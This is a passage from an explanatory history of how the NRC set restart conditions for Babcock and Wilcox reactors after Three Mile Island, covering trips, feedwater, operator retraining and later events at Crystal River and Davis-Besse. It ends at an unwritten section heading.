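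Even with the new settings, the relief valve could still open in some cases. In its 27 June evaluation of Rancho Seco's compliance, the NRC (1979) noted that pressure falls after a reactor trip, which can start high pressure injection. The pumps can then raise the pressure back up to the valve's setting. The agency expected operators to stop injection before that happened, once the coolant was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. The crew still had to judge when to stop the pumps, but they now had a temperature rule to use instead of the pressurizer level. The valve might also open if control rods withdrew by mistake or if the coolant lost too much boron, a chemical that absorbs neutrons, and under the cautious assumptions of a safety analysis the new settings made no difference to those cases.

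The utilities gave up the ability to keep these reactors running after a turbine shutdown or a loss of electrical load by reducing power to 15 per cent, because doing so required the relief valve.

Lowering the trip point also meant that smaller pressure swings could trip the reactor. Normal pressure was about 2,155 psi, so the margin shrank from 200 psi to 145. Engineers later calculated that raising the trip point back to 2,355 psi would have a negligible effect on how often the relief valve opened and might reduce the number of reactor trips. The lower trip point had therefore added little protection once the other changes were in place, and most of the protection probably came from the higher valve setting and the new direct trip.

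### A trip that did not wait for the pressure to rise

The NRC also required a hard-wired reactor trip on a loss of main feedwater, a turbine shutdown, or both. "Hard-wired" means the signal travels through dedicated electrical connections. The agency accepted a control-grade circuit for the restart and left a safety-grade one for later. Safety-grade equipment takes longer to design, buy and install because it has to meet standards of redundancy and qualification that control-grade equipment does not.

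At Rancho Seco, the turbine signal came from an existing relay in the turbine and generator protection system. For the feedwater signal, the utility installed two pressure switches, one on the discharge line of each main feedwater pump. Low pressure closed the switches. Either signal operated a relay that sent current to coils in the reactor's trip breakers. The breakers opened, the control rod drives lost power, and the rods fell into the core.

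The new trip and the existing safety-grade trip used different coils in the same breakers. The existing coils opened the breakers when they lost power, so an electrical failure would shut the reactor down, but the new coils needed power to work. Each of the two new coils had its own supply, but the circuits that detected turbine and feedwater faults shared one battery source. If that source failed, shutdown would have to wait for the high-pressure trip, as it had before the change.

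This was a reasonable compromise for a quick addition. The NRC was mainly concerned that a fault in the new circuit might disable the old one, but it was satisfied that the two were independent. An inspector confirmed that the new circuit had passed its tests, and the utility promised to test it every month. Operators could use a key to switch off the feedwater part of the circuit during startup and shutdown, when low feedwater pressure is normal. The shift supervisor kept the key, and an indicator in the control room showed when the switch was off.

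The new trip saved water in the steam generators, though perhaps less than the earlier rough estimate of six minutes to boil dry suggests. In one detailed calculation for a plant of this type, the steam generators boiled dry about three and a half minutes after the reactor tripped and lost its feedwater at the same moment. Such calculations usually assume more decay heat than a real core produces, so the true time may be between three and a half and six minutes. In either case, the crew still needed auxiliary feedwater within minutes.

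### What the feedwater work meant at Rancho Seco

The order for Rancho Seco called for an upgrade in the "timeliness and reliability" of auxiliary feedwater. The details came from the utility's own letter of 27 April, which listed nine tasks. Only two added equipment (flowmeters and control room alarms). The rest were procedures, training and tests.

The plant had two auxiliary feedwater pumps, both of which started automatically. One had a steam turbine and an electric motor on the same shaft, so it could run on steam without power from the grid. The other had only a motor, and if the plant lost outside power, operators had to connect it by hand to a supply backed by a diesel generator. If the first pump's turbine also failed, they had to connect that pump's motor by hand to a second diesel-backed supply.

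The utility left these connections manual. It wrote instructions for making them and kept the keys in an office next to the control room. NRC staff checked that the operators knew the procedure. An automatic connection would have removed a job from a crew already busy after a loss of power, but it would have required more design work and testing.

Each auxiliary feedwater pump at Rancho Seco had slightly more capacity than the plant needed. The plant's operating limits required enough feedwater to remove decay heat equal to 4.5 per cent of full power, or about 125 megawatts. Babcock and Wilcox calculated that removing this heat, together with the heat from the reactor coolant pumps, took about 760 gallons a minute. In tests each auxiliary pump delivered at least 780, a margin of under 3 per cent, so either pump could supply enough water if the other failed.

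The valves needed attention because closed valves had kept water from reaching the steam generators at Three Mile Island. During quarterly pump tests at Rancho Seco, an open valve let water recirculate instead of going to the steam generators. The utility now had to station an operator at this valve during the tests, in continuous contact with the control room, to close it when told to or if contact was lost. The utility also added a related bypass valve to its list of locked valves and had a second person check valve positions after tests and maintenance.

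The utility clamped ultrasonic flowmeters to the pipes feeding the two steam generators to show whether the water was arriving. These meters measure flow by its effect on a beam of sound sent through the water. Their readings only had to agree with the calculated flow to within 20 per cent, so they could not confirm a 3 per cent capacity margin. But similar meters could have alerted the crew at Three Mile Island to the closed valves sooner.

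The new alarms alerted the crew when the system had received a signal to start. Rancho Seco already had an alarm for a start by the emergency safety system. It added alarms for a loss of all the reactor coolant pumps, low pressure at both main feedwater pumps, and a manual start of the motor-driven auxiliary pump.

The plant's storage tank held enough water for about 24 hours. After that, operators had to open or close four valves by hand to draw from the plant reservoir, within about 40 minutes of the low-level alarm. This was much easier than the other tasks because the crew had a day to prepare.

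### Controlling feedwater without the integrated control system

The integrated control system normally adjusted the valves that regulated auxiliary feedwater at Rancho Seco. The plant already had safety-grade bypass valves with their own motors, and the utility wrote a procedure for using them instead. Operators would close the valves that the system controlled, start the pumps, and adjust the bypass valves from the control room while watching the flow and the water level.

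The utility also tested how the normal valves responded to losing compressed air or their control signal. Without air, both opened fully. Without a signal, one stopped half open and the other 60 per cent open, although both were specified to stop half open. The NRC accepted this. A valve that fails open keeps water flowing, though it can cause overcooling if nobody intervenes. The bypass valves also opened fully on an emergency signal, so the procedure included steps for taking manual control of them afterwards.

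NRC staff walked through the procedures with the operators but could not check everything before restart. The utility still had to confirm the pumps' minimum flow immediately after startup and demonstrate manual control through the bypass valves below 15 per cent power.

These changes made the crew more likely to notice a feedwater failure and correct it. But nothing on the utility's list made the automatic pumps start sooner, so a faster response depended mostly on the crew. The NRC did not estimate how much more reliable the system had become. As part of the long-term work, it wanted further reliability studies to confirm that a crew could restore lost auxiliary feedwater in a reasonable time.

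### Extra questions for Davis-Besse

The required feedwater work varied by plant. For example, Rancho Seco had to install flow indicators before restart, but Crystal River could install them afterwards. Davis-Besse had two further tasks of its own, according to the NRC's later list of requirements from the orders.

The first requirement was to re-examine the transient of September 1977. Toledo Edison had already sent the NRC an evaluation of it, but the accident at Three Mile Island gave the agency reason to question whether the utility had drawn the right lessons.

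The second task concerned the water level in the steam generators. Before the accident, the NRC had allowed Davis-Besse's operators to hold the level at 35 inches in most events that needed auxiliary feedwater. This was very probably the 3-foot setting that had prompted the memos of concern at Babcock and Wilcox in late 1978. A low level reduces the risk of overcooling, but it leaves less water to remove heat and support natural circulation. After the accident, the NRC wanted to know whether 35 inches was still adequate given the new small-break studies. Toledo Edison finished both tasks before restart.

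### New calculations for small breaks

Babcock and Wilcox did the small-break analysis for the plants as a group. It sent the NRC the main study on 7 May 1979 and several supplements over the next two and a half weeks. The NRC found that the study's main assumptions covered Rancho Seco, so the plant's utility did not have to commission a separate study.

The company found that for breaks smaller than 0.04 square feet (a round hole about 2.7 inches across), the steam generators, high pressure injection and operator action would together keep the core cool. The steam generators mattered because a hole that small might not carry away all the decay heat by itself.

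The company also tested a hole of 0.01 square feet, about 1.4 inches across, with no feedwater. In one case the feedwater never returned, and operators started high pressure injection after 20 minutes. In another the feedwater came back after 20 minutes. In both cases the core stayed under water and the fuel cladding remained below 800 °F, against a regulatory limit of 2,200 °F.

From these and related results, NRC staff concluded that a plant could lose all its main feedwater, even with the relief valve stuck open, without uncovering the core, as long as auxiliary feedwater or two high pressure injection pumps started within 20 minutes. Three Mile Island 2 had met that condition after eight minutes, so the calculation was reassuring only if crews also left injection running when the plant needed it.

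If all feedwater was lost, operators could manually open the relief valve and use two injection pumps to push cold water through the core. The valve was dangerous, but sealing it off would have removed a last means of cooling. Cold water entering a hot reactor vessel at high pressure can also stress the steel. Babcock and Wilcox expected valves inside the vessel to protect its wall by letting hot water from the core mix with the cold water. The NRC accepted this for the restart and asked for a detailed report later.

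These calculations called for caution because the company had already reported, in April 1978, that its earlier small-break studies did not use the worst location for a break. It reanalysed the plants with the break at the outlet of a reactor coolant pump. *Analysis of Small Breaks in the Reactor Coolant Pump Discharge Piping* (1978) showed that operators had to act early in the accident for the emergency cooling to meet the required criteria.

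The restart studies also did not cover every way a crew might handle the coolant pumps. The company's warning about stopping the pumps late reached the NRC eight days after the agency finished evaluating Rancho Seco.

The paperwork also took longer than the physical work. The NRC later listed September 1979 as the completion date for the small-break analyses, procedures and training, but noted that all seven plants had finished them before restart. The last plant received permission to restart on 6 July, so the September date probably refers to follow-up documents.

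### Work that could wait until the plants were running

Denton's (1979) draft restart letter for Rancho Seco, *Removal of Suspension of Operation of Rancho Seco*, gave the utility seven days to propose operating limits and tests for the flowmeters, the new trip and the changed pressure settings. The limits and tests would become part of the plant's technical specifications. Until the NRC approved them, the order required the utility to keep the changes in place. The utility also had 30 days to submit a schedule for the long-term modifications and to send the NRC the model behind the small-break analysis for review. So the staff had accepted the results of that analysis for restart before they finished examining its method.

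The long-term hardware and analysis included:

- a safety-grade version of the new reactor trip, with a further signal for a significant fall in steam generator level
- a failure mode and effects analysis of the integrated control system
- further improvements to auxiliary feedwater
- a study of how cold injection water would affect the reactor vessel
- evidence that the relief and safety valves would not open too often

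Postponing the safety-grade trip was easier to defend than postponing the control system analysis. The plants already had a working version of the trip, with the high-pressure trip as a backup. But the NRC let the plants restart before anyone had finished a systematic study of how the control system could fail, and relied on operators to take over auxiliary feedwater by hand. It accepted that risk even though it had named reliance on the control system as one of its reasons for stopping the plants.

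Babcock & Wilcox delivered the vessel study as its *Thermal-Mechanical Report* (1980). By then the question also applied to other vendors' reactors, and the NRC extended the requirement to all pressurized water reactors. The small-break method took longer. *B&W's Small-Break LOCA ECCS Evaluation Model* (Savani, Paljug and Schomaker, 1982) described the revised model more than three years after the plants restarted.

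The control system stayed under review even longer. The utilities' owners' group later reassessed it and the emergency feedwater controls, and the NRC evaluated that work in a supplement to its *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group*.

NRC staff also wanted a common standard for how these plants should respond to an upset. The NRC's review of the design's sensitivity recorded criteria under which an ordinary reactor trip or a failure of main feedwater control should not normally start emergency core cooling or move the pressurizer level outside the gauge's range. The criteria also called for equipment to stop feedwater from overfilling the steam generators, whereas the restart conditions had mainly dealt with too little feedwater.

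## What did the operators have to relearn?

The NRC stopped the seven reactors because of their design, but much of that design could not be changed in a few weeks. The steam generators still held little water, and several of the new measures worked only if operators used them correctly. So the NRC required both new equipment and operator retraining before the reactors could restart.

Retraining crews was harder than teaching them something new. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor during the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, later argued that the Three Mile Island operators had done what their instructors taught them. If he was right, other crews had learned the same habits and would have to unlearn them.

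### A full pressurizer in an emptying system

Operators had learned to cut back injection when the pressurizer level rose. That works while liquid fills the rest of the primary system, but not once steam collects there:

water in pressurizer = total water − (volume of the rest of the system − steam in the rest of the system)

In a made-up plant, the pipes, reactor vessel and steam generator tubes are full with 10,000 cubic feet of water, and the pressurizer holds another 800. The plant loses 500 cubic feet through a leak, and 1,000 cubic feet of steam forms in the pipes. The pipes, vessel and tubes now have room for only 9,000 cubic feet of water, so the other 1,300 must be in the pressurizer. The pressurizer holds over 60 per cent more water than before, although the plant has lost almost 5 per cent of its total.

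On 5 April the NRC told Babcock and Wilcox licensees to instruct operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone, but to check pressure and other readings too. It also had the licensees review whether their procedures helped operators recognise and prevent steam pockets, and cool the core if any formed.

"Check other readings" is vague advice for someone with two minutes to act. A more useful number is the margin to boiling, which engineers call subcooling:

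subcooling = boiling point at the current pressure − coolant temperature

On 17 April the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the commissioners, recommended that control rooms always show operators how close the coolant was to boiling. It also recommended that operators use the full range of the core-outlet thermometers that many plants already had. The NRC sent out these recommendations four days later with *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979). Until a plant had a display of the margin to boiling, its operators could work it out from the pressure, the hot leg temperature and a printed steam table.

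Rancho Seco's staff also revised all their emergency procedures so that operators would confirm important readings on a second instrument channel. This helps when a gauge is broken, but it would not have corrected the misreading of the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer really was filling up, so a second gauge would have shown the same level.

### When to leave the injection pumps alone

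The NRC's rule of 5 April applied whenever low pressure had automatically started high pressure injection. Operators had to leave it running until one of two conditions held:

- Both low pressure injection pumps, which supply large amounts of water once the pressure has fallen, were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- High pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and every hot and cold leg temperature was at least 50 °F below the boiling point at the current pressure.

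If the 50 °F margin disappeared after they stopped injection, they had to start it again.

The crew at Three Mile Island stopped two injection pumps in the first eleven minutes, and both stops would have broken the new rule. They stopped the first pump after about two and a half minutes of injection and the second after eight and a half, and by then the coolant was boiling. For most of the first hour it stayed near 550 °F, its boiling point at that pressure. The new rule would have required it to cool to about 500 °F before the crew could stop injecting.

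The NRC had told operators not to override automatic safety equipment, but long injection of cold water at high pressure can stress the reactor vessel. On 21 April, 16 days after issuing the rule, the NRC amended it to let operators override the equipment if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe, and gave a threat to the vessel as its example. The procedures also had to limit how far below boiling the coolant went and how long injection ran. Operators now had to keep the coolant cool enough not to boil without making the vessel too cold for its pressure.

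By June the rule had changed again, at least at Rancho Seco, where the NRC-approved procedure kept the 50 °F margin but no longer required 20 minutes of injection first. A likely reason is that 20 minutes of pumping after a minor upset could refill the system and push the pressure up to the relief valve's setting. The simpler rule relied more on accurate temperature readings and on somebody comparing them with the pressure.

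### Feedwater by hand

After a loss of main feedwater, operators at Rancho Seco had to immediately check that the auxiliary pumps had started, that water was reaching the steam generators and that the water levels were right. If the integrated control system failed, they had three ways to restore feedwater, and the preferred one was manual control through the bypass valves.

The procedures separated immediate actions, which operators had to know by heart, from follow-up actions, which they could look up. This limited what they had to remember in the first minutes, but they still had to recognise the problem before they could choose the right procedure. The loss-of-coolant procedure had three separate parts for a leak that a single makeup pump could keep up with (makeup pumps normally top up the coolant), a larger but still small break, and a major rupture.

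Until the automatic trip was ready, crews also had to be prepared to shut the reactor down by hand. In April the NRC listed six conditions that called for a prompt manual trip, including a loss of main feedwater, a turbine shutdown and a low water level in a steam generator. The control-grade trip later installed at Rancho Seco covered only the loss of feedwater and the turbine shutdown.

Other instructions required maintenance staff to tell operators whenever they took a safety system out of service or returned it. A plant relying on its steam generators for cooling needed two independent auxiliary feedwater paths, each able to carry the full flow. If it no longer had both, it had 72 hours to restore them and, failing that, another 12 hours to switch to a different method of cooling. If it had no full-capacity path, operators had to stop the nuclear reaction within an hour. The NRC also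 wanted "very early notification" of serious events, and on 21 April it replaced that phrase with a one-hour deadline and an open telephone line.

### Training on the vendor's simulator

Babcock and Wilcox's training session on the accident began with about four hours of class discussion, then moved to the company's simulator, a replica control room driven by a computer model of the plant. Instructors first ran the accident as it had happened, including the operators' mistakes, and showed how the crew should have controlled it. They then restarted it and let the trainees regain control by several methods. Other exercises began with falling pressure and boiling coolant, and the trainees had to return the plant to a stable state with the coolant below its boiling point.

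The President's Commission on the accident found that, before March 1979, the training simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. Operators trained on it before then had therefore never practised responding to that combination, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

Every licensed operator at the seven plants eventually had to take the course, though the deadlines differed. All of Rancho Seco's licensed operators had finished it by the time the NRC evaluated the plant on 27 June.

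The course was limited because trainees knew beforehand which accident they would face and that the relief valve would be open. They could practise the response, but not the much harder task of recognising a stuck-open valve at four in the morning, among many alarms, when the instruments indicate that it is shut.

### What the audit at Rancho Seco found

NRC staff questioned seven of the 14 licensed operators and senior operators who worked shifts at Rancho Seco. They asked how to diagnose and respond to a small break, what had happened at Three Mile Island, and what the plant had changed as a result. They also asked how to tell whether the coolant was boiling, and how to start auxiliary feedwater and keep it going if the plant lost outside power.

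The auditors found that the operators did not know enough about how to verify natural circulation, and that several misunderstood the opening sequence of the accident. That misunderstanding is surprising three months after an accident that had closed their own plant, although the written chronology was long and technical.

The plant's training staff and a consultant, General Physics Corporation, gave further training on the accident and gave every licensed person more instruction on natural circulation. NRC staff verified both, and judged that the operators could otherwise have handled a similar event.

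Questioning seven people is enough to find a gap that many operators share, but it can easily miss one person's misunderstanding. If the auditors chose their seven at random and three of the 14 had the same gap, they had a 90 per cent chance of questioning at least one of the three. If only one person had it, the chance was 50 per cent.

A written exam covered the rest. The utility gave it to all 22 licence holders at the plant, including those who did not work shifts. Anyone who scored below 90 per cent had to stay off licensed duties, take more training, and pass a different but equivalent paper. The NRC reviewed the questions and the marking. A high score showed that someone knew the rules, but not how quickly they would apply them with alarms sounding.

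The NRC later extended retraining well beyond these seven plants. Its *Task IA2 Operating Personnel Training and Qualifications* required all operating licensees and licence applicants to improve the training and qualifications of control room operators. This fitted the problem better than retraining for one make alone, because crews at any pressurized water reactor could misread the pressurizer level.

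### Keep the pumps running, then stop them all

At Three Mile Island, the core began to heat up soon after the operators stopped the last reactor coolant pumps. The NRC therefore told Babcock and Wilcox licensees on 5 April that operators must keep at least one pump running in each loop if high pressure injection started while the pumps were running. On 21 April it repeated that it preferred pumped flow to natural circulation.

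The NRC gave similar instructions to plants of the other two makes. Before the accident, Westinghouse and its customers had generally held the opposite view, that operators should promptly stop all the pumps after a loss of coolant. The disagreement led to a series of meetings, and the NRC staff asked the vendors for more detailed analysis.

Babcock and Wilcox had already calculated that the core would stay cool during a small break if the pumps ran throughout or stopped at the beginning. NRC staff asked what would happen if the pumps ran for a while and then stopped. The company presented preliminary results in Bethesda, Maryland, on 18 July, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979).

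| Reactor coolant pumps after a small break | What happens to the coolant | Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run throughout | More water escapes, but a mixture of steam and water keeps moving | Cooled |
| Stop at the beginning | Less water escapes | Cooled |
| Stop once steam fills most of the system | The remaining water settles and may not cover the core | Uncovered for about ten minutes in one calculation |

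With the pumps running, more liquid can escape through the break than high pressure injection replaces. The company found that if steam filled about 63 per cent or more of the system when the pumps stopped, the water left in the vessel would not cover the core.

In the ten-minute case, the pumps stopped when the system was 90 per cent steam, and two trains of injection pumps were working. The company assumed that the dry fuel lost no heat. On that assumption, the fuel warmed by 5 °F a second and would reach the regulatory temperature limit in about half the time the core was uncovered.

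The danger applied to breaks between 0.025 and 0.2 square feet, or round holes about 2 to 6 inches across. The system would not lose enough water through a smaller hole to reach 63 per cent steam, and a larger one would lower the pressure fast enough for low pressure injection to take over. A single stuck relief valve makes a hole of only about 0.01 square feet, so the calculation covered a different case from Three Mile Island, where the crew had also cut back injection.

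Babcock and Wilcox thought such a break very unlikely because no pipe connection on its primary systems was in that size range. NRC staff replied that the true range might be wider, and asked whether it would include two safety valves stuck open. They also doubted the model, which divided the plant into six regions instead of the usual 23 and gave steam fractions several per cent lower, making the result look milder. But the model also assumed that steam and water mixed evenly while the pumps ran, which maximised the calculated water loss, and its assumption about dry fuel probably exaggerated the heating.

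The NRC staff consulted the other two vendors instead of waiting for a better model, and those vendors' calculations also supported stopping the pumps immediately. On 26 July the NRC reversed its instruction for every pressurized water reactor. Operators now had to stop all the reactor coolant pumps immediately if the reactor had tripped and low coolant pressure had started high pressure injection.

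The April instruction to keep the pumps running had been in force for 112 days. It was based on the last stage of one accident, when the system was already full of steam and only moving coolant protected the core. Stopping the pumps then was a mistake, but that did not mean crews should keep them running after every small break. Nobody could guarantee that the pumps would keep running. They stop if the plant loses outside power, and at Three Mile Island the operators had stopped them because they were vibrating. A crew that followed the instruction could therefore reach the most dangerous state through no fault of its own.

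The NRC had good reason to issue some instructions within days, since dozens of reactors were running and their crews might repeat the errors of 28 March. The rules on pressurizer level and injection addressed those errors, and the NRC kept them with amendments. The pump rule needed a calculation that nobody had done. Because the rule contradicted Westinghouse's existing practice, the NRC should have asked for that calculation before imposing the rule on the company's customers. To its credit, the agency kept asking questions after issuing the rule, and it changed the rule eight days after the July meeting.

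All seven Babcock and Wilcox plants had permission to restart by 6 July, so their crews had qualified under the old instruction. The NRC now gave licensees 30 days to analyse a range of break sizes and pump-stopping times and to write new guidelines. They had 45 days to revise their procedures and retrain every licensed operator.

Stopping the pumps under the new rule also left the crew dependent on natural circulation, a weak point of most Babcock and Wilcox plants. Rancho Seco's operators had failed in June to explain properly how to verify it. The NRC told these plants to strengthen the flow by raising the water level in the steam generators after stopping the pumps. Crews would also sometimes stop the pumps when there was no leak, because overcooling can lower the pressure enough to start injection. Babcock and Wilcox had calculated that in one severe case of overcooling, a broken main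 steam line, the timing of the pump stop made little difference.

In the longer term, the NRC wanted equipment to stop the pumps automatically. Babcock and Wilcox was considering a circuit that would do this when high pressure injection had started and the pump motors were drawing little current, a sign that the pumps were moving mostly steam. Until then, every plant had to keep two licensed operators in the control room whenever the reactor was running, so that someone could stop the pumps while the crew dealt with everything else.

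## How did the plants return to service, and did the changes hold?

Duke Power's three Oconee reactors got permission to restart first, on 18 May 1979. Crystal River and Davis-Besse waited until 6 July. The NRC released each plant once its engineers had finished checking the utility's work.

| Plant | NRC order | Permission to restart | Days under order | Days out of service before permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
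| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | 7 May | 18 May | 11 | about 20 for the first unit closed |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | 17 May | 31 May | 14 | at least 21 |
| Rancho Seco | 7 May | 27 June | 51 | 60 |
| Crystal River 3 | 16 May | 6 July | 51 | 74 |
| Davis-Besse 1 | 16 May | 6 July | 51 | at least 57 |

The figures for Arkansas and Davis-Besse are minimums because both reactors were already out of service by 10 May. A reactor also needs time to heat up and reconnect to the grid after it gets permission to restart, so each utility lost a little more generation than the table shows.

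### Why some plants waited longer

NRC engineers reviewed the utilities' letters and Babcock and Wilcox's calculations in Bethesda, and the rest of the checking took place at the plants. The visit to Rancho Seco revealed the operators' weak grasp of natural circulation, which would never have shown up in a letter.

Some plants spent 51 days under order and Oconee only 11. The delay must have come mostly from work at individual plants, because Babcock and Wilcox had sent its last supplement to the shared small-break study by late May, about a month or more before the three slowest plants got permission to restart. Crystal River had to put every licensed operator through the simulator course first, and crews from all seven reactors needed the vendor's simulator. Toledo Edison had two extra studies to finish for Davis-Besse. Rancho Seco's staff needed more training after the NRC's audit. By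 contrast, Duke could use much of the same design work and many of the same procedures for Oconee's three nearly identical reactors.

Nobody worked out how many days each of these causes added, so the longer waits are poor evidence that Rancho Seco, Crystal River and Davis-Besse were more dangerous than Oconee.

### Six unfinished reactors

By the autumn of 1979 the NRC was asking whether the changes had gone far enough. On 25 October Denton wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about its two unfinished reactors at Bellefonte, and sent similar letters to every utility with a permit to build a Babcock and Wilcox plant. In the NRC's *10 CFR 50.54 Request Regarding the Design Adequacy of Babcock & Wilcox* (1979), he said the agency was considering whether to halt all or part of the construction of these plants.

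Denton acknowledged that the once-through steam generator had advantages. It produces slightly superheated steam, and because it holds little water, a broken steam line does less harm. But the operating plants had experienced fairly severe overcooling events, and he now suspected that the design as a whole was too sensitive to feedwater upsets. His list of possible causes included the size of the pressurizer, which was not among the five features in the May orders.

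The NRC was starting a six-month study of Crystal River to look for accident sequences that were unusually likely to damage the core. Its analysts would use event trees, which follow what could happen after a first failure, and simplified fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Meanwhile, the utilities had to report when they would install the equipment that the study might affect, and whether it was more practical to stop installing it or to finish and change it later. Each utility also had to show that the core would stay cool in its plant's worst overcooling event with only safety systems working and no operator action for ten minutes.

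An unfinished reactor has no fuel in it, so halting construction would not have prevented an accident in the meantime. The main argument for a halt was the cost of changing equipment after installation. In money alone, a halt pays off if

p × (C_late − C_early) > D

Here p is the chance that the study leads to a change, C_late and C_early are the costs of making it after and before installation, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a utility has borrowed $500 million at 10 per cent interest. A six-month halt costs it $25 million in interest alone. If p is one half, halting saves money only if the late change costs at least $50 million more than the early one. Stopping work on a few systems would cost less than stopping the whole site, but the example shows why a utility far into construction would want to carry on.

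Denton decided on 22 January 1980 that construction could continue on six reactors, two each at Midland and Bellefonte and Units 1 and 4 of the Washington Public Power Supply System. *Babcock and Wilcox Nuclear Plants Under Construction* (Plesset, 1980), a letter from the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, reported that the committee agreed in April. The committee cited the state of construction, the design improvements the utilities had already begun, and the Washington utility's promise of further studies. It understood that the NRC could still impose more requirements.

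Tom Novak of the NRC staff said at the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Subcommittee Meeting on Babcock and Wilcox Water Reactors* (1980) that construction was going ahead at the applicant's risk. The May 1979 orders did not apply to the plants under construction, but he called this "a technicality" because many of them had already made similar changes.

This decision was reasonable, but it carried a risk, because the more a utility has spent on a finished system, the harder it is for a regulator to insist on replacing it. None of the six reactors went into service, so the NRC never had to decide whether to insist.

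### Crystal River, 26 February 1980

Crystal River 3 tripped from about full power at 14:23 on 26 February, five weeks after Denton's decision, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No.80-10* (1980). The commission's *Crystal River 3 Reactor Trip from Approximately 100% Full Power* (1980), a letter to the utilities with operating Babcock and Wilcox reactors, traced the event to a failure in the power supplies for the non-nuclear instrumentation. These instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels around the plant. Operators and the integrated control system rely on them.

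The loss of power disrupted the feedwater and opened the relief valve. High pressure injection started, and about 40,000 gallons of water, roughly half the volume of such a plant's primary system, eventually went through the pressurizer's relief and safety valves into the containment.

The new pressure settings could not have prevented this, because an electrical fault opened the valve regardless of pressure. In the risk formula, the NRC had reduced the part of p_open that came from high pressure but not the part that came from electrical faults. It had also let the utilities postpone the failure study of the integrated control system until after restart.

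The new rules on injection did hold. The crew kept pumping in water as the pressurizer filled. This left a great deal of contaminated water in the containment, but the core was undamaged.

Similar events had happened before the one at Crystal River. In March 1978 a dropped light bulb short-circuited a similar power supply at Rancho Seco, and the reactor coolant cooled by about 300 °F in roughly an hour. Oconee had another upset in November 1979. The NRC had already issued a bulletin on the loss of instrument power before the Crystal River event, and planned an addendum afterwards.

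### A new order and a second review

NRC staff met Babcock and Wilcox and its customers several times in March. The utility that ran Rancho Seco then promised three actions in a letter, and Denton made them binding with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmatory Order* of 14 April 1980. The utility had to:

- show operators clearly which instruments and controls had failed or become unreliable, and train them to respond by hand
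- find out, by design review and by testing, what various combinations of lost instruments and controls would do
- correct the electrical faults that could open the relief valve or the pressurizer's spray valve when instrument power failed

Rancho Seco was shut for refuelling and maintenance, and Denton's order required the work before the plant restarted. He wrote that every operating Babcock and Wilcox plant needed these actions in good time, but the order did not shut down a running reactor. The NRC treated the new fault as one to fix at the next convenient outage, although it had caused a more serious upset than any at the seven plants in the month before the 1979 shutdown.

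Robert Tedesco, who had led the feedwater group in April 1979, now took charge of a new task force on the Babcock and Wilcox design. He told the advisory subcommittee on 8 April that the Crystal River event had not seriously threatened public health and safety. Denton still would not accept a plant that reacted to a transient by discharging 40,000 gallons of water from its primary system. Tedesco thought these reactors had experienced "too many of these undesirable events" for their short operating history, which he put at about 38 reactor-years. Counting from the licence dates adds a few more years, but not enough to change his point.

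The task force published a draft of its report, NUREG-0667, on 2 April, before finishing the section on how much each recommendation reduced the risk. Its recommendations favoured limiting the consequences of upsets, though Tedesco also wanted utilities to keep looking for ways to prevent them. In the longer term, the task force wanted common criteria for how a plant should respond to an expected transient. Without them, nobody could say whether Crystal River had responded badly enough to justify a design change.

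The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on NUREG-0667* (1980) broadly supported NUREG-0667's recommendations. But the committee thought NRC staff were increasingly telling the industry which solution to use when the industry might find a better one. It also warned that a preoccupation with one vendor could draw attention away from problems at other reactors. One such problem was loss of instrument power, since many plants, even recent ones, did not keep the circuits for operators' instruments separate and independent.

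The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that a second set of instruments would not always solve the problem either, because two sets can disagree and leave the crew to guess which is right. The committee also noted that in many plants, stopping the reactor coolant pumps under the new rule would also stop the pressurizer spray, the main means of lowering the pressure. It wanted the NRC to consider a separate water supply for the spray.

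The caution about other vendors was justified, because instrument power supplies have little to do with the shape of a steam generator. The Babcock and Wilcox design did affect how quickly a false signal could turn into a large upset.

The NRC divided the task force's recommendations into two groups. Utilities had already made the changes in the first group or were making them. The NRC had not required the second group, although some utilities adopted parts of it. The NRC closed the issue for operating plants in March 1983, leaving other programmes to confirm that the changes were adequate. It closed the task force's item in September 1984, less than nine months before Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater.

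### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

Davis-Besse was running at 90 per cent power when it lost part of its main feedwater. The reactor tripped, and then the rest of the feedwater failed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 125*, both steam generators boiled dry. With nothing to remove the heat, the primary system's pressure rose until the relief valve opened. The valve opened and closed twice, then opened again and stayed open for an unknown time, so the pressure fell quickly.

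Auxiliary feedwater should have prevented all this. An operator trying to start it early pressed the wrong pair of buttons on the steam and feedwater rupture control system, the same system that had started the trouble at this plant in 1977. The system responded as if both steam generators had a broken pipe and shut off their water. Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and tripped. Staff ran to the equipment rooms and restored the flow by hand after about 12 minutes.

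The event exposed two limits of the 1979 changes. The new direct trip did not cover a partial loss of main feedwater, which is how the event began. Also, tripping the reactor before the pressure reaches the relief valve's setting keeps the valve shut only while something removes the decay heat. Once the steam generators were dry, the pressure rose to the valve's setting even though the reactor had already shut down.

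It did not help that the valve had to work three times. At the rate before the accident, at least two stuck valves in 146 openings, the chance that it would stick at least once in three was

1 − (1 − 2/146)³ ≈ 0.04

or about one in 25.

Davis-Besse's worst weakness was in its auxiliary feedwater system. Steam turbines drove both pumps, so one kind of fault could stop the pair. Rancho Seco did not have this problem. The NRC had made the reliability of auxiliary feedwater a central issue in 1979, yet Davis-Besse returned to service without a backup pump of a different kind. Toledo Edison added a motor-driven pump after the 1985 event.

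The crew at Davis-Besse did better than the equipment. They recognised that the plant had lost its feedwater, knew where to go to restore it, and did so. An operator closed the block valve behind the relief valve as a precaution, which kept the relief valve's third opening from causing a long loss of coolant. The 1979 calculations for Rancho Seco had allowed 20 minutes to restore cooling water, but Davis-Besse had less backup because its high pressure injection pumps could not force water in at normal operating pressure. The plant stayed shut for about a year and a half.

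### Rancho Seco, 26 December 1985

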